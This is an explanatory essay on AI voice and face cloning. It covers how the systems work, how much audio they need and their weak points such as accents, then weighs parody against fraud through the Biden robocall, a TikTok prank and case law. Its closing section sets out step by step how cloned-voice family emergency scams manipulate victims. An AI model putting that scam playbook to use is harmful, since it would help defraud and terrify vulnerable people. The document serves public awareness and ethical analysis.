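# AI Impersonation of Voices and Likenesses: Telling Harmless Parody from Fraud Against Relatives

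## How do machines copy a person's voice or face?

Synthetic impersonation is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to make speech, images or video that appear to come from a particular real person. Much of the technology grew out of decades of work on ordinary speech synthesis, which most people know from telephone menus, navigation devices and digital assistants. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, treats the latest systems as another step in that work, except that their output is now natural enough that listeners sometimes mistake it for human speech.

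A voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person from a recording of them, can be used for parody or fraud. Suppose a young man called Daniel has a few videos online, and his sister uses one to clone his voice. She plays the clone at their grandmother's birthday party, with Daniel sitting at the table, in a sketch where "Daniel" begs for bail money after the police catch him stealing the cake. A month later, a stranger clones Daniel's voice from the same video, phones the grandmother and uses the clone to beg her for bail money.

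In both cases Daniel is the person imitated, whose voice or likeness somebody copies. A person's likeness is the set of features by which others recognise them, chiefly face, voice and name. The grandmother is the person addressed, who hears or sees the imitation and may believe it. The sketch is a parody, an imitation made to comment or amuse, which works only if the audience recognises it as one. The call is a family emergency scam, a fraud in which the caller poses as a relative in trouble or as someone holding or helping that relative. The word "deepfake" does not fit both cases well. King defines it as artificial content intended to deceive the perceiver into believing that it is natural, which would exclude the sketch, but people commonly use the word for both.

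### From a short recording to a new sentence

Voice cloning is a branch of text-to-speech, the conversion of written words into spoken ones. Older text-to-speech systems had a fixed set of voices, and each voice could require tens of hours of recordings from a single speaker. A cloning system takes both the text and a sample of the voice it should use.

First, a component called a speaker encoder reduces that sample to a list of numbers, called an "embedding". Recordings of the same person produce similar lists, while recordings of different people produce dissimilar ones. Most of these encoders were first developed for speaker recognition, the task of telling speakers apart, according to *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025). That origin affects what the numbers capture. According to King, they mostly reflect the physical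 build of the speaker's vocal tract and carry little about accent or habits of speech, and a single list would not be enough to rebuild anyone's voice from nothing. It is enough in practice because the model that produces the speech has already learned from many speakers, and the list only has to steer it towards a voice it can already make.

Such a list of numbers describes how someone sounded on one occasion, through one microphone. A person's voice changes with mood, health, age and company, and embeddings pick up some of that variation along with traces of the recording conditions. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rejects the analogy with a fingerprint that the word "voiceprint" implies.

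Many recent systems give the model the voice sample itself in coded form, instead of a separate list of numbers describing the voice (an embedding). The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes the Qwen Team's system, which can use either method. An embedding allows cloning in real time, while a sample with its transcript better preserves the speaker's rhythm and intonation.

The second step generates speech. The same text can be spoken in many ways. In King's example, a speaker can stress any of the three words in "I like apples". Earlier systems learned an average of the possibilities, which sounded flat. Current systems pick one plausible rendition at random, so two runs on the same text differ slightly. In the design that King considers the most important at present, the model works much like a chatbot. Software called an audio codec represents sound as a sequence of "audio tokens"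 from a finite set. The model takes the text and the voice sample as context, predicts the next token, adds it to the context and predicts again. Five seconds of speech can take 250 to 400 tokens. Other systems use a method from image generation, starting with random noise and gradually refining it into a spectrogram, a chart of the frequencies in a sound over time.

In the third step, a decoder turns the tokens or the spectrogram into playable audio. The decoder leaves faint, often inaudible irregularities in the signal, which detection software looks for.

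None of these steps changes the model. Engineers call the method "zero-shot" because the system has not been trained on the voice it copies. With a longer recording, a developer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on one speaker.

### Changing a live voice, and changing a face

Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. One person talks, and the software produces the same words in another person's voice. An encoder extracts what was said and removes as much as it can of what identifies the speaker. A decoder then produces the words again using a numerical description of the target speaker. The separation is never complete because pitch and timing carry both the message and the speaker's identity, so the output tends to keep some traits of the original speaker.

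Voice conversion can run live. King cites developers' figures showing delays of 50 and 71 milliseconds for two recent research systems, and considers 50 short enough for conversation. Live systems have little time to look ahead, so they make only simple adjustments to pitch and copy the original speaker's timing almost unchanged, which preserves much of the speaker's delivery, whether the speaker is a comedian or a stranger.

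A caller who answers questions promptly could still be using text-to-speech, though this was less likely a few years ago. The Qwen Team measured 97 milliseconds between the arrival of text and the first packet of sound, so most of the delay now comes from composing the reply.

Face-swapping software finds the face in each frame of a video and extracts its expression, angle and lighting. A model that has learned what the imitated person looks like then draws that person's face with the same expression and angle, and the software blends the new face into the frame. The body, the gestures and usually the voice still belong to the original performer. Lip synchronisation starts from genuine footage of the imitated person and redraws only the mouth and the area around it to match a new soundtrack, which may itself be a voice clone. Newer video generators can create an entire scene from a written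 description and some reference images, without a performer.

### How much audio a clone needs

The three-second figure often cited in fraud warnings comes from VALL-E, a research system that Microsoft presented in 2023. Its developers trained it on about 50,000 hours of speech and showed that it could imitate an unfamiliar speaker from a three-second sample. King questions how much the system took from the sample. Its published demonstrations failed to reproduce Scottish accents, for instance, which suggests that it found a roughly similar voice in its training data. By January 2026, three-second cloning was a routine product feature. The Qwen Team lists it alongside support for ten languages in a system trained on more than five million hours of speech.

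Three seconds of recorded speech is enough to produce some imitation of a voice. How much a longer sample improves the result depends on the system and on what one measures. For models that generate picture and sound together, *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports that similarity to the real speaker stopped improving at about four seconds. Human listeners in the tests for *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) rated similarity at 3.87 out of 5 with two seconds of audio, 4.02 with six, and hardly higher with eight. *RSE-TTS* (2026) describes a system that kept improving for longer. Its average similarity score, computed by software, rose from 0.38 with three seconds to 0.57 with 24, and all 30 speakers in the test benefited. *Alania-2* (2026), which describes a Turkish system, recommends samples of 20 to 30 seconds, though the system accepts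 ones as short as three.

These numbers are not on the same scale. King warns against comparing listener ratings across experiments, because people judge each sample against the others they have just heard. King also doubts that the automatic scores predict human judgement. A reasonable reading is that a few seconds of audio capture the general sound of a voice, and that up to half a minute can give a closer match. Many voicemail greetings and holiday videos are longer than that.

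Copying a person's manner of speaking takes a much longer recording than copying the basic sound of their voice. In *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested samples of between 30 seconds and 30 minutes on a single system. The match in speech rate, emphasis and intonation generally improved up to about ten minutes and then levelled off, while the basic sound of the voice barely changed. Listeners who compared the output with genuine recordings rated the system modestly higher when it had ten minutes of speech than a standard system working from ten seconds, at 3.5 against 2.9 out of 5 in Chinese and 3.5 against 3.1 in English.

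### What clones still get wrong

Accent is the best-documented weakness of cloned voices. In *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026) recorded two Scottish and two Australian speakers, cloned them with two leading research systems, and asked listeners from the same regions to compare the clones with real recordings of the same sentences. For the Scottish voices, average accent ratings were between 2.0 and 2.5 out of 5. The Australian voices did better, at 2.8 to 3.2. Listeners could also mark individual parts of words as sounding wrong, and on average they marked around a fifth of them. In earlier work cited in the paper, people distinguished recordings of themselves from clones with 87% accuracy, relying mainly on accent and intonation.

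In *Singlish, Can or Not?*, Kukanov and Chai (2026) found the same pattern in Singapore. Given a short sample, two current systems kept the speaker's tone of voice but shifted the accent towards generic English. They kept local particles such as "lah" but lost their intonation. The cause is largely the training data, since further training on 50 Singaporean speakers brought the accent closer, even for speakers who were new to the systems. The weakness will therefore probably shrink, though unevenly, as developers collect more regional speech.

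Spontaneous speech is harder to imitate than reading aloud. *OSynth* (2026), a set of simulated meetings, used voices cloned from unscripted speech, but the results could still sound read aloud. The clones spoke at 181 words a minute, compared with 135 for the original speakers, and pauses fell from 48% of the time to 19%. The software mostly did not reproduce the hesitations people make while thinking.

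Voice-cloning systems also have trouble conveying strong emotion, which matters for the bail call. The system in *Word-Level Emotional Expression Control in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2025) can change emotion from one word to the next, but only within a fixed set, and its developers acknowledge that it cannot blend anger and sadness into despair. *Toward Natural Emotional Text-To-Speech System with Fine-Grained Non-Verbal Expression Control* (2026) reports that research on emotional speech has concentrated on words and often ignored laughter, screams and sighs. Current systems may well do better than these two papers suggest, since both describe research at a particular date and others are working on the same problems.

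A frightened relative would be unwise to rely on any of these faults to detect a fake voice on the phone. An inconsistent accent is much harder to notice in a short sample, as King observes, and a poor connection hides many flaws.

### What people use cloning for

King tentatively traces the term "voice cloning" to work published in 2012 by Junichi Yamagishi and collaborators, who made synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease, which gradually takes away the ability to speak. Patients who record enough speech in time can later type and have a machine speak in something close to their own voice. Companies now offer this as a service. It is a serious defect for these patients if the synthetic voice loses their accent, because the accent is part of what made the voice theirs.

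A less visible accessibility use of voice cloning is generating training data for speech recognition software. This software works poorly for people with impaired speech, partly because recording enough examples tires them. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026) examines whether a clone made from one recorded utterance can supply additional training material, and treats as an open question whether the clone keeps the features of impaired speech that the software needs to learn.

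In dubbing, a voice clone lets actors speak languages they don't know. The accent problem is then reversed, because the original speaker's accent can leak into the new language. Cho and Lee (2026) work on preventing this in *Accent Analogy Guidance*. Other uses include personal assistants, games and virtual avatars (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026, *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*). Cloning is also used in comedy. Impressionists have always copied voices, and cloning lets people with no talent for mimicry, such as Daniel's sister, do the same.

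Cloning a voice from a tiny sample can help people who cannot easily record more. Someone who can no longer speak may have left only a few old recordings, and for someone whose speech is impaired, each extra sentence is an effort. In other cases, the technique may mainly serve people who have not asked permission because, as King remarks, any commercial use would require the speaker's consent, and a consenting speaker could generally supply far more audio.

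### Why the file does not show its purpose

The software turns a text and a voice sample into speech in the same way for a sketch as for a fraud. The traces that the decoder leaves can at best indicate that a machine made the speech. They would be present in the birthday recording, the bail call, and the synthetic voice of a patient telephoning a friend.

The words are a better clue, though a weak one. A plea for money in a relative's voice is suspicious, but that plea is also the joke in the sister's sketch, and her script could match a scammer's word for word. A scam can also begin with a greeting that asks for nothing. The file doesn't show whether Daniel agreed to the imitation, or whether the grandmother knew about it when she listened.

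The same file can be reused for a different purpose. If a guest at the party saved the sister's recording and a stranger later played it over the phone to Daniel's grandfather, who had missed the party, the parody would become a fraud.

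## What separates a harmless imitation from a harmful one?

The birthday sketch and the bail call can share a voice, a script and even a recording, so the difference must be in how people make, use and hear the imitation. Several features could distinguish a harmless imitation from a harmful one: whether the maker wants the person addressed to believe it, what else the maker wants, whether the person imitated has agreed, whether the person addressed has agreed, whether anyone discloses that the voice is synthetic, how realistic the imitation is, and how much it harms each of the two people.

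An important difference is how long the maker needs people to believe the imitation. A fraudster needs the victim to believe it at least until the money has moved, and preferably until it is too late to get it back. A prankster needs the victim to believe it at first and find out afterwards, while a parodist needs the audience to see through it from the start.

Suppose Daniel's sister also uses her clone of his voice to phone their grandmother and beg for bail money. After a minute, she breaks in to say it was a joke.

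| Feature | Sketch at the party | Prank call, revealed after a minute | Scammer's bail call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the maker want the grandmother to believe it? | No | Yes, for a minute | Yes, at least until she has paid |
| What is the maker after? | Laughter | A fright, then laughter | Money |
| Has Daniel agreed? | Perhaps | Perhaps | Almost certainly not |
| Has the grandmother agreed? | In effect, as a member of the audience | No | No |
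| Does anyone disclose the imitation? | The setting makes it plain | Yes, but late | No |
| How realistic must it be? | Recognisable is enough | Convincing for a minute | Convincing to someone frightened |
| Harm to Daniel | Embarrassment at most | Perhaps a family quarrel | A stranger has used his voice to rob his grandmother |
| Harm to the grandmother | None likely | A minute of fear, possibly worse | Fear, lost money, perhaps shame |

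The grandmother's agreement is the hardest of these to judge. Nobody asks party guests to consent to a sketch, but she can see Daniel grinning across the table and can object or leave. The prank works only if she has not agreed beforehand, so if she laughs afterwards, she is forgiving her granddaughter for something she had no chance to refuse.

How realistic a clone sounds is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. An excellent clone may make the sketch funnier, and a scammer may need only a rough one to fool a frightened listener. The bail call can also harm Daniel, even if he never hears it, because his grandmother will remember his voice asking for the money and may hesitate the next time he really needs help.

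For its first minute, the prank puts the grandmother in the same position as the victim of the scam. The sister can choose when to own up, but she has no control over what her grandmother does before then, such as hanging up and calling the bank, or running for her coat and falling on the stairs.

### Why no single feature is enough

An imitation can be obvious without a label, so the lack of one doesn't show that it is harmful. A video that circulated in 2019 put the actor Steve Buscemi's face on the actress Jennifer Lawrence's body. Flattery and Miller (2024), in *Deepfakes and Dishonesty*, conclude that its maker was most likely not dishonest. On their account, people act dishonestly when they intentionally distort the facts as they see them, in a context where they understand that many people would expect the facts. Viewers could tell at once from the mismatch between face and body that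 this was not such a context, much as readers of a historical novel don't expect every conversation in it to have taken place.

A label can also fail to make an imitation honest. Flattery and Miller set three conditions: the maker attaches a disclosure, does so to prevent deception, and believes it will work. Someone who adds a label only to avoid legal trouble, while hoping a few viewers will miss it, does not meet the second condition. Someone who puts the notice in the closing credits probably doesn't meet the third, since anyone can foresee that many viewers will never get that far.

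A label also does little to protect the person imitated. In a study reported by PsyPost, deepfake videos damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. Fact-checks made participants less likely to believe the footage but did not reverse the damage. But most of the ill feeling had faded by the end of the week.

The consent of the person imitated protects only that person. If Daniel is short of money, he might lend his voice to a friend who makes the bail call and shares the proceeds. Daniel has fully agreed to the clone, but his grandmother is still robbed. A much milder example is the robocalls (automated calls that play a recording) that Eric Adams sent out as mayor of New York, in which a clone of his own voice spoke the languages of various communities in the city. Adams had consented, but a listener could reasonably have concluded that he spoke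 her language. Flattery and Miller judge a similar charity film, in which David Beckham appears to speak nine languages, partly dishonest for this reason, however true its message about malaria.

Even a deception that lasts can be innocent. If Daniel's sister uses his voice to lure their grandmother to a surprise party, their grandmother believes the call until the party begins, but few people would blame the sister. Dishonesty can also be blameless in much graver matters, as Flattery and Miller show with the example of families who lied to the Gestapo about the Jews they were hiding.

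Actual harm also fails as a single test. A grandmother who quickly recognizes a fake call asking for bail money may lose nothing, but the caller has still tried to steal from her.

### The stranger in the house

A good-natured imitation can also be harmful, as a prank that spread on TikTok in October 2025 showed. Young people sent their parents or friends AI-generated pictures of a dishevelled, supposedly homeless man inside their home and waited for the reaction.

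The man in the pictures was usually invented, so the prank was not synthetic impersonation in the strict sense, and nobody's consent to being imitated was at issue. The pictures still affected the people who received them. In Jackson County, Oregon, many parents believed an intruder was in the house and called 911. Sheriff's deputies responded to several such calls, all of them hoaxes, according to Daily Tidings' *Oregon Sheriff Warns Teens After AI ‘Homeless Man’ TikTok Prank*. The sheriff's office warned that the prank may amount to initiating a false report, a misdemeanour, and that offenders may have to repay the cost of the response. If a SWAT team, a heavily armed police unit, responds, the charge carries at least ten days in jail.

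Police in Salem, Massachusetts, also warned of criminal charges and said the prank dehumanised homeless people, who had no part in it. An official told Good Morning America that officers can't tell at first whether such a call is real, so they have to treat each one as if it might be. Tangermann, in *Police Issue Warning About “AI Homeless Man” Prank*, quotes a blunter statement: "this behavior is not a 'prank' — it is a crime." Authorities in Brown County, Ohio, charged two juveniles, according to *TikTok’s ‘AI Homeless Man’ Prank Draws Police Warnings, Teen Charges in Ohio*, from the news aggregator Particle.news.

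The prank also reached Britain and China. *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classes the British and American cases as an incident rather than a hazard because the pictures had already disrupted emergency services. The OECD's *AI-Generated Prank Images Cause Police Response and Public Resource Waste in China* (2025) records that false alarms also led police in China to mobilise.

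Presumably very few of these teenagers wanted armed officers at the door, but they did want to frighten their parents, and frightened parents call the police. The sister's prank call is safer in one respect, because she is on the line and can stop when she hears it going wrong. Someone who sends a picture and waits for a reply doesn't have that control, and the parent may call the police before learning the truth. One user whose post Tangermann reproduces had to get a younger sister to talk the victim out of calling the police, and found this very funny.

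### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, 9,581 automated calls went out to voters in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The message urged Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", as if voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid a street magician $150 to make the recording. He later said he had meant it as a warning about the dangers of AI.

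The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, rejected that defence. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how Kramer set up the calls. He put the word "malarkey" in the script because he regarded it as Biden's catchphrase. He had the calls display the mobile number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was helping to run a campaign for Biden and knew nothing about the calls. By eight o'clock that evening, the number's owner had received eleven calls from strangers.

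Kramer compared himself to someone who slips through airport security on behalf of a security agency to expose flaws. The comparison has some merit. On 8 February the FCC confirmed that existing limits on artificial voices in phone calls also cover AI-generated ones, and Kramer has claimed that the rules would never have changed without him. But a security agency that runs such a test knows about it in advance and reports the result. The morning after the calls, Kramer sent the magician a link to a news story with the message "shhhhhhh". According to the magician, Kramer also said that nobody could trace the calls and asked him to delete their emails. Kramer took responsibility only on 26 February, five weeks after the calls and three days after the magician had gone to the press.

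The FCC found that he had intended both to defraud and to cause harm. The law on false caller identification requires only intent, so the agency did not have to show that anyone had stayed at home because of the call. It set the fine at $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls its staff had checked, then doubled it to $6 million because of the gravity of the conduct.

In June 2025, however, a state jury acquitted Kramer of eleven counts of voter suppression and eleven of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The jurors did not necessarily endorse his motive. Kramer had also argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, and that the voter suppression law therefore did not apply. The jurors may have accepted either defence or simply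 had a reasonable doubt.

Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, had meanwhile sued him in federal court. Kramer never responded, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual claims as admitted. All three voters had realised that the caller was not Biden, and all three had voted. In its *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire nevertheless found Kramer liable, because they were still victims of an unlawful attempt to keep them from voting. The court added that his acquittal did not prevent this, because the civil claims fell under other statutes and needed less proof than a criminal conviction. In November 2025 the judge awarded each voter $7,500 and banned Kramer from similar conduct nationwide. According to Free Speech for People, which gave the League legal help, the injunction covers deceptive and coercive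 robocall schemes that intimidate voters.

Kramer has refused to pay the voters or the FCC, according to an Associated Press report in Insurance Journal (2025). He may be able to delay paying the fine because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026, in *FCC v. AT&T*, which did not involve him, that an FCC penalty is not binding until the Justice Department sues to collect it and wins. The court hearing that suit considers the case afresh, without deferring to the agency's findings, according to a law firm's briefing, Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026). If the department sues, a second jury could consider whether Kramer meant his call as a warning.

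### The voices of the dead

A dead relative cannot agree or object to being imitated. Some people leave a voice clone behind without planning to. For example, a patient with motor neurone disease who recorded enough speech to keep a synthetic voice may have agreed to its use in conversation but never thought about what the family might do with it after the patient's death.

Whether an imitation is harmful depends largely on who hears it. A widow who types a sentence and plays it to herself in her husband's voice deceives nobody, because she is both the maker and the listener. The case would be different if she played the children a message in which their father appeared to take her side in a quarrel over his will. Even if they knew the voice was synthetic, they might still feel its authority.

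Most public examples involve famous people, whose estates can at least formally consent or refuse. Scott's *You Need a Consent Policy Before Your Team Ships the Voice* reports that Netflix rebuilt the actor Gene Wilder's voice for a reality show with his estate's approval, and that some people still called it "digital necromancy". Wilder's widow said that the show celebrated the warmth he had brought to his role. An heir's approval is some evidence of what the dead person would have wanted, but heirs can be wrong about that or disagree with each other.

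Flattery and Miller discuss a synthetic Salvador Dalí who greets visitors at a museum in Florida, and a recording in which John F. Kennedy appears to deliver the speech he was assassinated before he could give. They consider both partly dishonest because neither man gave the performance. That seems too strict for the museum. Most visitors presumably know that Dalí is dead, so his greeting, like the Buscemi video, is not presented in a factual context. Their objection is stronger for the Kennedy recording, which someone could easily mistake for an archive tape, and for the 2016 film *Rogue One*, in which the late Peter Cushing appeared to act. The film carried no notice, and some of its audience probably assumed he was alive.

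### Satire that loses its context

Suppose a guest films the birthday sketch and posts ten seconds of it, without the laughter, to the family's group chat. An uncle who stayed at home hears what sounds like Daniel begging for bail money and believes it. Has the sister deceived him?

Flattery and Miller would assess each person's act separately. If the uncle forwards the clip in good faith, he spreads a falsehood but is not dishonest. A cousin who knows it is fake and forwards it to alarm people is doing something close to lying. If the cousin doesn't care whether anyone believes it, Flattery and Miller class the act as "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. They compare the sister to a man who tells a fishing story to a friend known for exaggerating. If the friend inflates the story, the man may have been unwise to tell it, but he was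 not dishonest, because he was talking only to the friend, just as the sister was performing for the people in the room.

Satirists who publish for the general public have a weaker defense. If they put a small watermark on a video, they can easily foresee that someone will crop it out and repost the video. People who see the cropped version are still part of the satirist's intended audience, so Flattery and Miller doubt that such a label clears the satirist of dishonesty.

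This would be too demanding if applied to all satire. Anybody can cut the joke out of a sketch, and satirists who had to answer for every careless or malicious repost could publish very little. But they can make the joke harder to remove. Flattery and Miller mention putting the disclosure inside the imitation itself, and the Buscemi video more or less does this, since any single frame shows that it is an imitation. In the sister's script, a clip of "Daniel" confessing to stealing the cake would be fairly safe to share on its own, but a clip of only the plea for money would not.

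A video by the French AIDS charity Solidarité Sida shows how much an imitation's effect can depend on its context. In the video, a fake Donald Trump gives a short speech dismissing concerns about AIDS. The charity openly called it fake news and said it wanted to move world leaders to act. Without that explanation, viewers would have seen what looked like a president playing down an epidemic.

### Purpose, effect or consent

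One way to handle such cases is to judge imitations by their purpose. The main advantage is that this gives an answer before anyone gets hurt. The three New Hampshire voters could identify no loss, and it is hard to explain what Kramer did to them without mentioning his purpose. Judging by purpose also avoids blaming the sister for what a stranger does with her sketch.

Because purposes are private and people lie about them, courts and regulators constantly infer purpose from conduct, as the FCC did from the borrowed phone number and the catchphrase. It also helps to ask what would have happened if the deception had worked perfectly. The sister would still have ended her prank by owning up, whereas the scammer would have had the money. In New Hampshire, voters would have stayed at home, and nothing in Kramer's conduct suggests that he had arranged to tell them they had been deceived.

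Reckless pranks are harder to deal with on this view. Flattery and Miller favour a broad reading of intention that partly covers them. On this reading, people bring about an outcome intentionally if it follows from what they wanted, they should have foreseen it, and they would have gone ahead even if they had. A teenager who sent the picture of the intruder is therefore responsible for the police response if they would have sent it knowing the police would come, but not if thinking it through would have stopped them, even though the parents were just as frightened and the deputies drove just as fast in either case.

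There is good reason to judge an imitation by its effect rather than its maker's intent. The people affected have to live with the result, whatever the maker intended. Effects are also easier to establish than motives, and they extend beyond the two people in the conversation. Philosophers have listed harms including damage to reputations and elections, and a general loss of trust in recordings, so that people stop believing genuine ones. Judging by harm can also explain why a deepfake that teaches students about deepfakes is usually acceptable.

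But judging strictly by effect leaves too much to luck. Under that test, a scammer does nothing wrong if the victim hangs up, and the sister does wrong if her uncle hears the clip. Defenders can reply that the test should count the harm the maker could have foreseen, whether or not it happened. That is sensible, but it brings back questions about what the maker knew or should have considered. The two tests then give the same result in most cases, including the intruder prank. They still differ over a scammer so inept that no one could fall for the call, which is wrong only under the test of purpose.

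Neither approach gives Daniel much of a complaint if his sister cloned his voice without asking but caused no harm. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, argues that he has one. A trespasser wrongs a landowner even if he damages nothing. If you owe someone £50 and he forges your signature on a cheque for that amount, he wrongs you even though he takes only what you owed. Kirkpatrick thinks people have a similar authority over their face and voice, because they have an interest in being the only source of actions that appear to be theirs. The right of publicity, which gives people in many US states some control over commercial uses of their identity, protects part of this interest, but Kirkpatrick's claim also covers uses that make no money. On this view, labelling an imitation does not make it permissible, just as admitting to a forgery does not make the forgery permissible.

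The argument relies on a case from the philosopher Carl Öhman, in which someone makes a pornographic deepfake that nobody else can ever see and that the person depicted can never find out about. Öhman expects most people to feel that this is wrong, and Kirkpatrick agrees, adding that no account based on harm can explain why. But he concedes that some readers won't share the feeling and that argument may not persuade them. Two other philosophers he discusses, Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins, doubt that a deepfake kept entirely private is inherently wrong.

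The argument could also forbid too much, since people draw, paint and mimic each other without permission all the time. Kirkpatrick answers by distinguishing depiction from simulation. A cartoonist interprets a politician through her own skill, while cloning software uses data from a person's body to produce a performance that the person never gave. Daniel's sister may therefore do an impression of him without asking, but may not clone him.

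The argument relies heavily on this distinction. A professional impressionist also works from recordings, and over the phone a gifted mimic could frighten the grandmother just as badly as a clone. Kirkpatrick's example of permissible satire is a crude drawing, which seems to rule out satire that clones a politician's voice. Few politicians would agree to be mocked, and constitutional law in the United States protects much parody that its targets never approved. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that copying someone's voice without asking requires a justification. Political satire can often provide one. A joke between siblings needs very little justification, provided that the sister stops if Daniel asks her to.

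Even in its strong form, the argument from consent does not distinguish the sketch from the scam. If Daniel agreed to neither, both wrong him in the same basic way, so Kirkpatrick has to find the difference in the harms that follow, which he calls secondary wrongs against the person imitated. The grandmother was not the one imitated, so her fear and lost savings need a separate explanation. Even if Daniel consented to the use of his voice, she could still object that the caller meant her to go on believing the imitation until she had paid.

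## How does a cloned-voice family emergency scam work, and what does it cost?

A stranger who phones Daniel's grandmother using a clone of Daniel's voice has to keep her believing it is him until she pays. She could learn the truth in a minute by calling Daniel, his sister or the police. The voice frightens her, and almost everything else in the call is meant to stop her from checking.

### How the call runs

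The call usually opens with what sounds like a relative in distress. Susan Monahan, an 81-year-old American who lost thousands of dollars, heard a frantic young adult call her "Grandma" and ask for help, according to CBS News' *How con artists use AI, apps, social engineering to target parents*. The plea is often only a few words long, so the listener has little to compare with the real voice. Crying distorts those words and gives the listener an explanation for anything that sounds wrong, since terrified people do sound unlike themselves.

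A second speaker then takes over, posing as a lawyer, a police officer or a kidnapper. The victim has never heard this person's voice, so she has nothing to compare it with, and she can no longer ask her relative a question that only the relative could answer. The switch also means the callers need only one or two prepared sentences in the cloned voice, rather than software that can hold a conversation.

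The callers also need to explain why the victim can't phone the relative directly. In July 2025, Sharon Brightwell of Florida heard a voice she took to be her daughter's, crying that she had hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving. The caller added that the police had taken her phone, according to The Nightly's *Sharon Brightwell*. An unanswered call to the daughter would then have seemed to confirm the story. A man who said he was the daughter's lawyer then asked for bail money.

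Scammers rush the victim so that she has no time to reconsider, and insist on secrecy so that she won't talk to anyone who might doubt the story. Brightwell's "lawyer" warned her not to tell the bank what the money was for, claiming this would harm her daughter's credit score. Callers used the same tactic long before voice cloning was common. In 2014 Connecticut warned that banks typically question older customers who withdraw large sums, and that scammers often tell their victims how to answer. Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association told a Senate hearing in July 2026 that an employee's judgement can matter as much as an algorithm when a customer seems frightened, secretive or coached, according to Retirement Living's *Senate hearing exposes growing threat of AI-assisted fraud targeting seniors*.

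The callers ask for a form of payment that the victim cannot cancel afterward. Brightwell put cash in a box, and a driver came to her house to collect it. Other victims wire money that an accomplice can pick up in cash within minutes. Paying once also shows that the victim believes the story, so the callers often come back for more. In a second call, they told Brightwell that the unborn child had died.

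### The same scam without a clone

Scammers can do all of this without AI. In the 2014 Connecticut case, a second caller addressed the victim by the same ethnic nickname for a grandmother that her grandson used. In January 2023, two elderly people in eastern Connecticut lost more than $10,000 to a caller who claimed to represent a state agency. The caller knew a relative's full name and said the relative was in custody more than an hour away, according to the Connecticut State Police's *SCAM ALERT*. The distance presumably helped the scam because the couple could not easily go and check.

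A family in Monroe, Connecticut, lost $30,000 in a similar way. The Monroe Sun reports that a supposed lawyer told a man his nephew was in jail and kept him on the phone while an associate drove to the house. The man's daughter handed over the cash and realised what had happened only when the caller kept ringing to ask for more. In both cases a supposed official did the talking and persuaded the victims largely by citing a few correct family details.

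Voice cloning weakens a check that officials used to recommend. In 2015, the State of Connecticut's *Aggressive new grandparent scam reported in state* advised anyone who received a suspected fake kidnapping call to ask to speak to the relative and listen to whether the voice sounded right. A stranger would have struggled to pass that test, but a clone may pass it, and a victim who asks for proof and gets it is likely to be more convinced than one who never asked. The same advice included contacting the relative on another phone or computer, which a clone doesn't prevent.

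Cloning may also make the scam easier to repeat, because the callers do not need an accomplice who can act. Benda told the Senate hearing that generative AI was "industrializing" traditional scams instead of replacing them. Police in Montgomery County, Maryland, warn in *Family member kidnapped or in distress scam* that fake video of a relative could come next, though they say it is not yet prevalent.

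### Five and a half hours in Martinez

Deborah Del Mastro, a 64-year-old Navy veteran in Martinez, California, was having breakfast with her husband at 10:22 a.m. on 14 May 2026 when she got a call from a local number. In *The Worst Day of My Life*, her written testimony to the Senate, Del Mastro (2026) says a man asked who she was, and she asked him the same. He said he had her daughter and asked whether she had panic attacks. Del Mastro then heard a woman crying and apologising to her mother, in what she recognised as the voice of her 37-year-old daughter, Sarah.

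The man came back on the line. He said Sarah had seen a drug deal and his boss in a Mexican cartel wanted $20,000 for her. He threatened to kill the family and to sell Sarah into sexual slavery. Del Mastro got dressed and left the house, mouthing to her husband that someone had kidnapped their daughter. "It has to happen now," the man told her, according to *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI*, a local television station's report (Quigley, 2026).

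He also told her to bring a phone charger and said that if they lost touch, she would never see Sarah again. This threat made hanging up to ring Sarah feel like the most dangerous thing she could do. In the shops she had to keep quiet and leave the line open so he could hear everything. If she was silent at other times, he asked where she was and what was going on.

Del Mastro did not have $20,000, and the callers took what she had in several payments. She wired $2,000 to Mexico from a Walmart and texted a picture of the receipt. The man replied that something had gone wrong and she would have to send it again. She couldn't, so he demanded the remaining $500 of the $2,500 he had first requested, which she sent from another shop. By then she had locked her keys in the car and had to ask her husband, Paul Cicco, to fetch her, and he sent the callers $1,700.

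About four hours into the call, she heard Sarah's voice again, this time very sad, saying she was sorry and loved her. Then a second man came on, harsher than the first. The callers wanted another $2,000 but settled for the $1,200 the couple had left, which brought the total to $5,400.

The kidnappers kept changing the supermarket where they would release Sarah. Once the couple had no more money to send, the man said she was at the entrance of a Walmart and told Del Mastro to call her, after preventing that call for five and a half hours. Sarah answered quietly that she was at work.

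The callers could collect all the payments in cash in Mexico, and Del Mastro told Quigley that she did not expect to get any of the money back. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports that local police were still investigating in October. Months after the call, Del Mastro told the Senate committee that she was still "completely traumatized" (*AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare*, Fox News, 2026).

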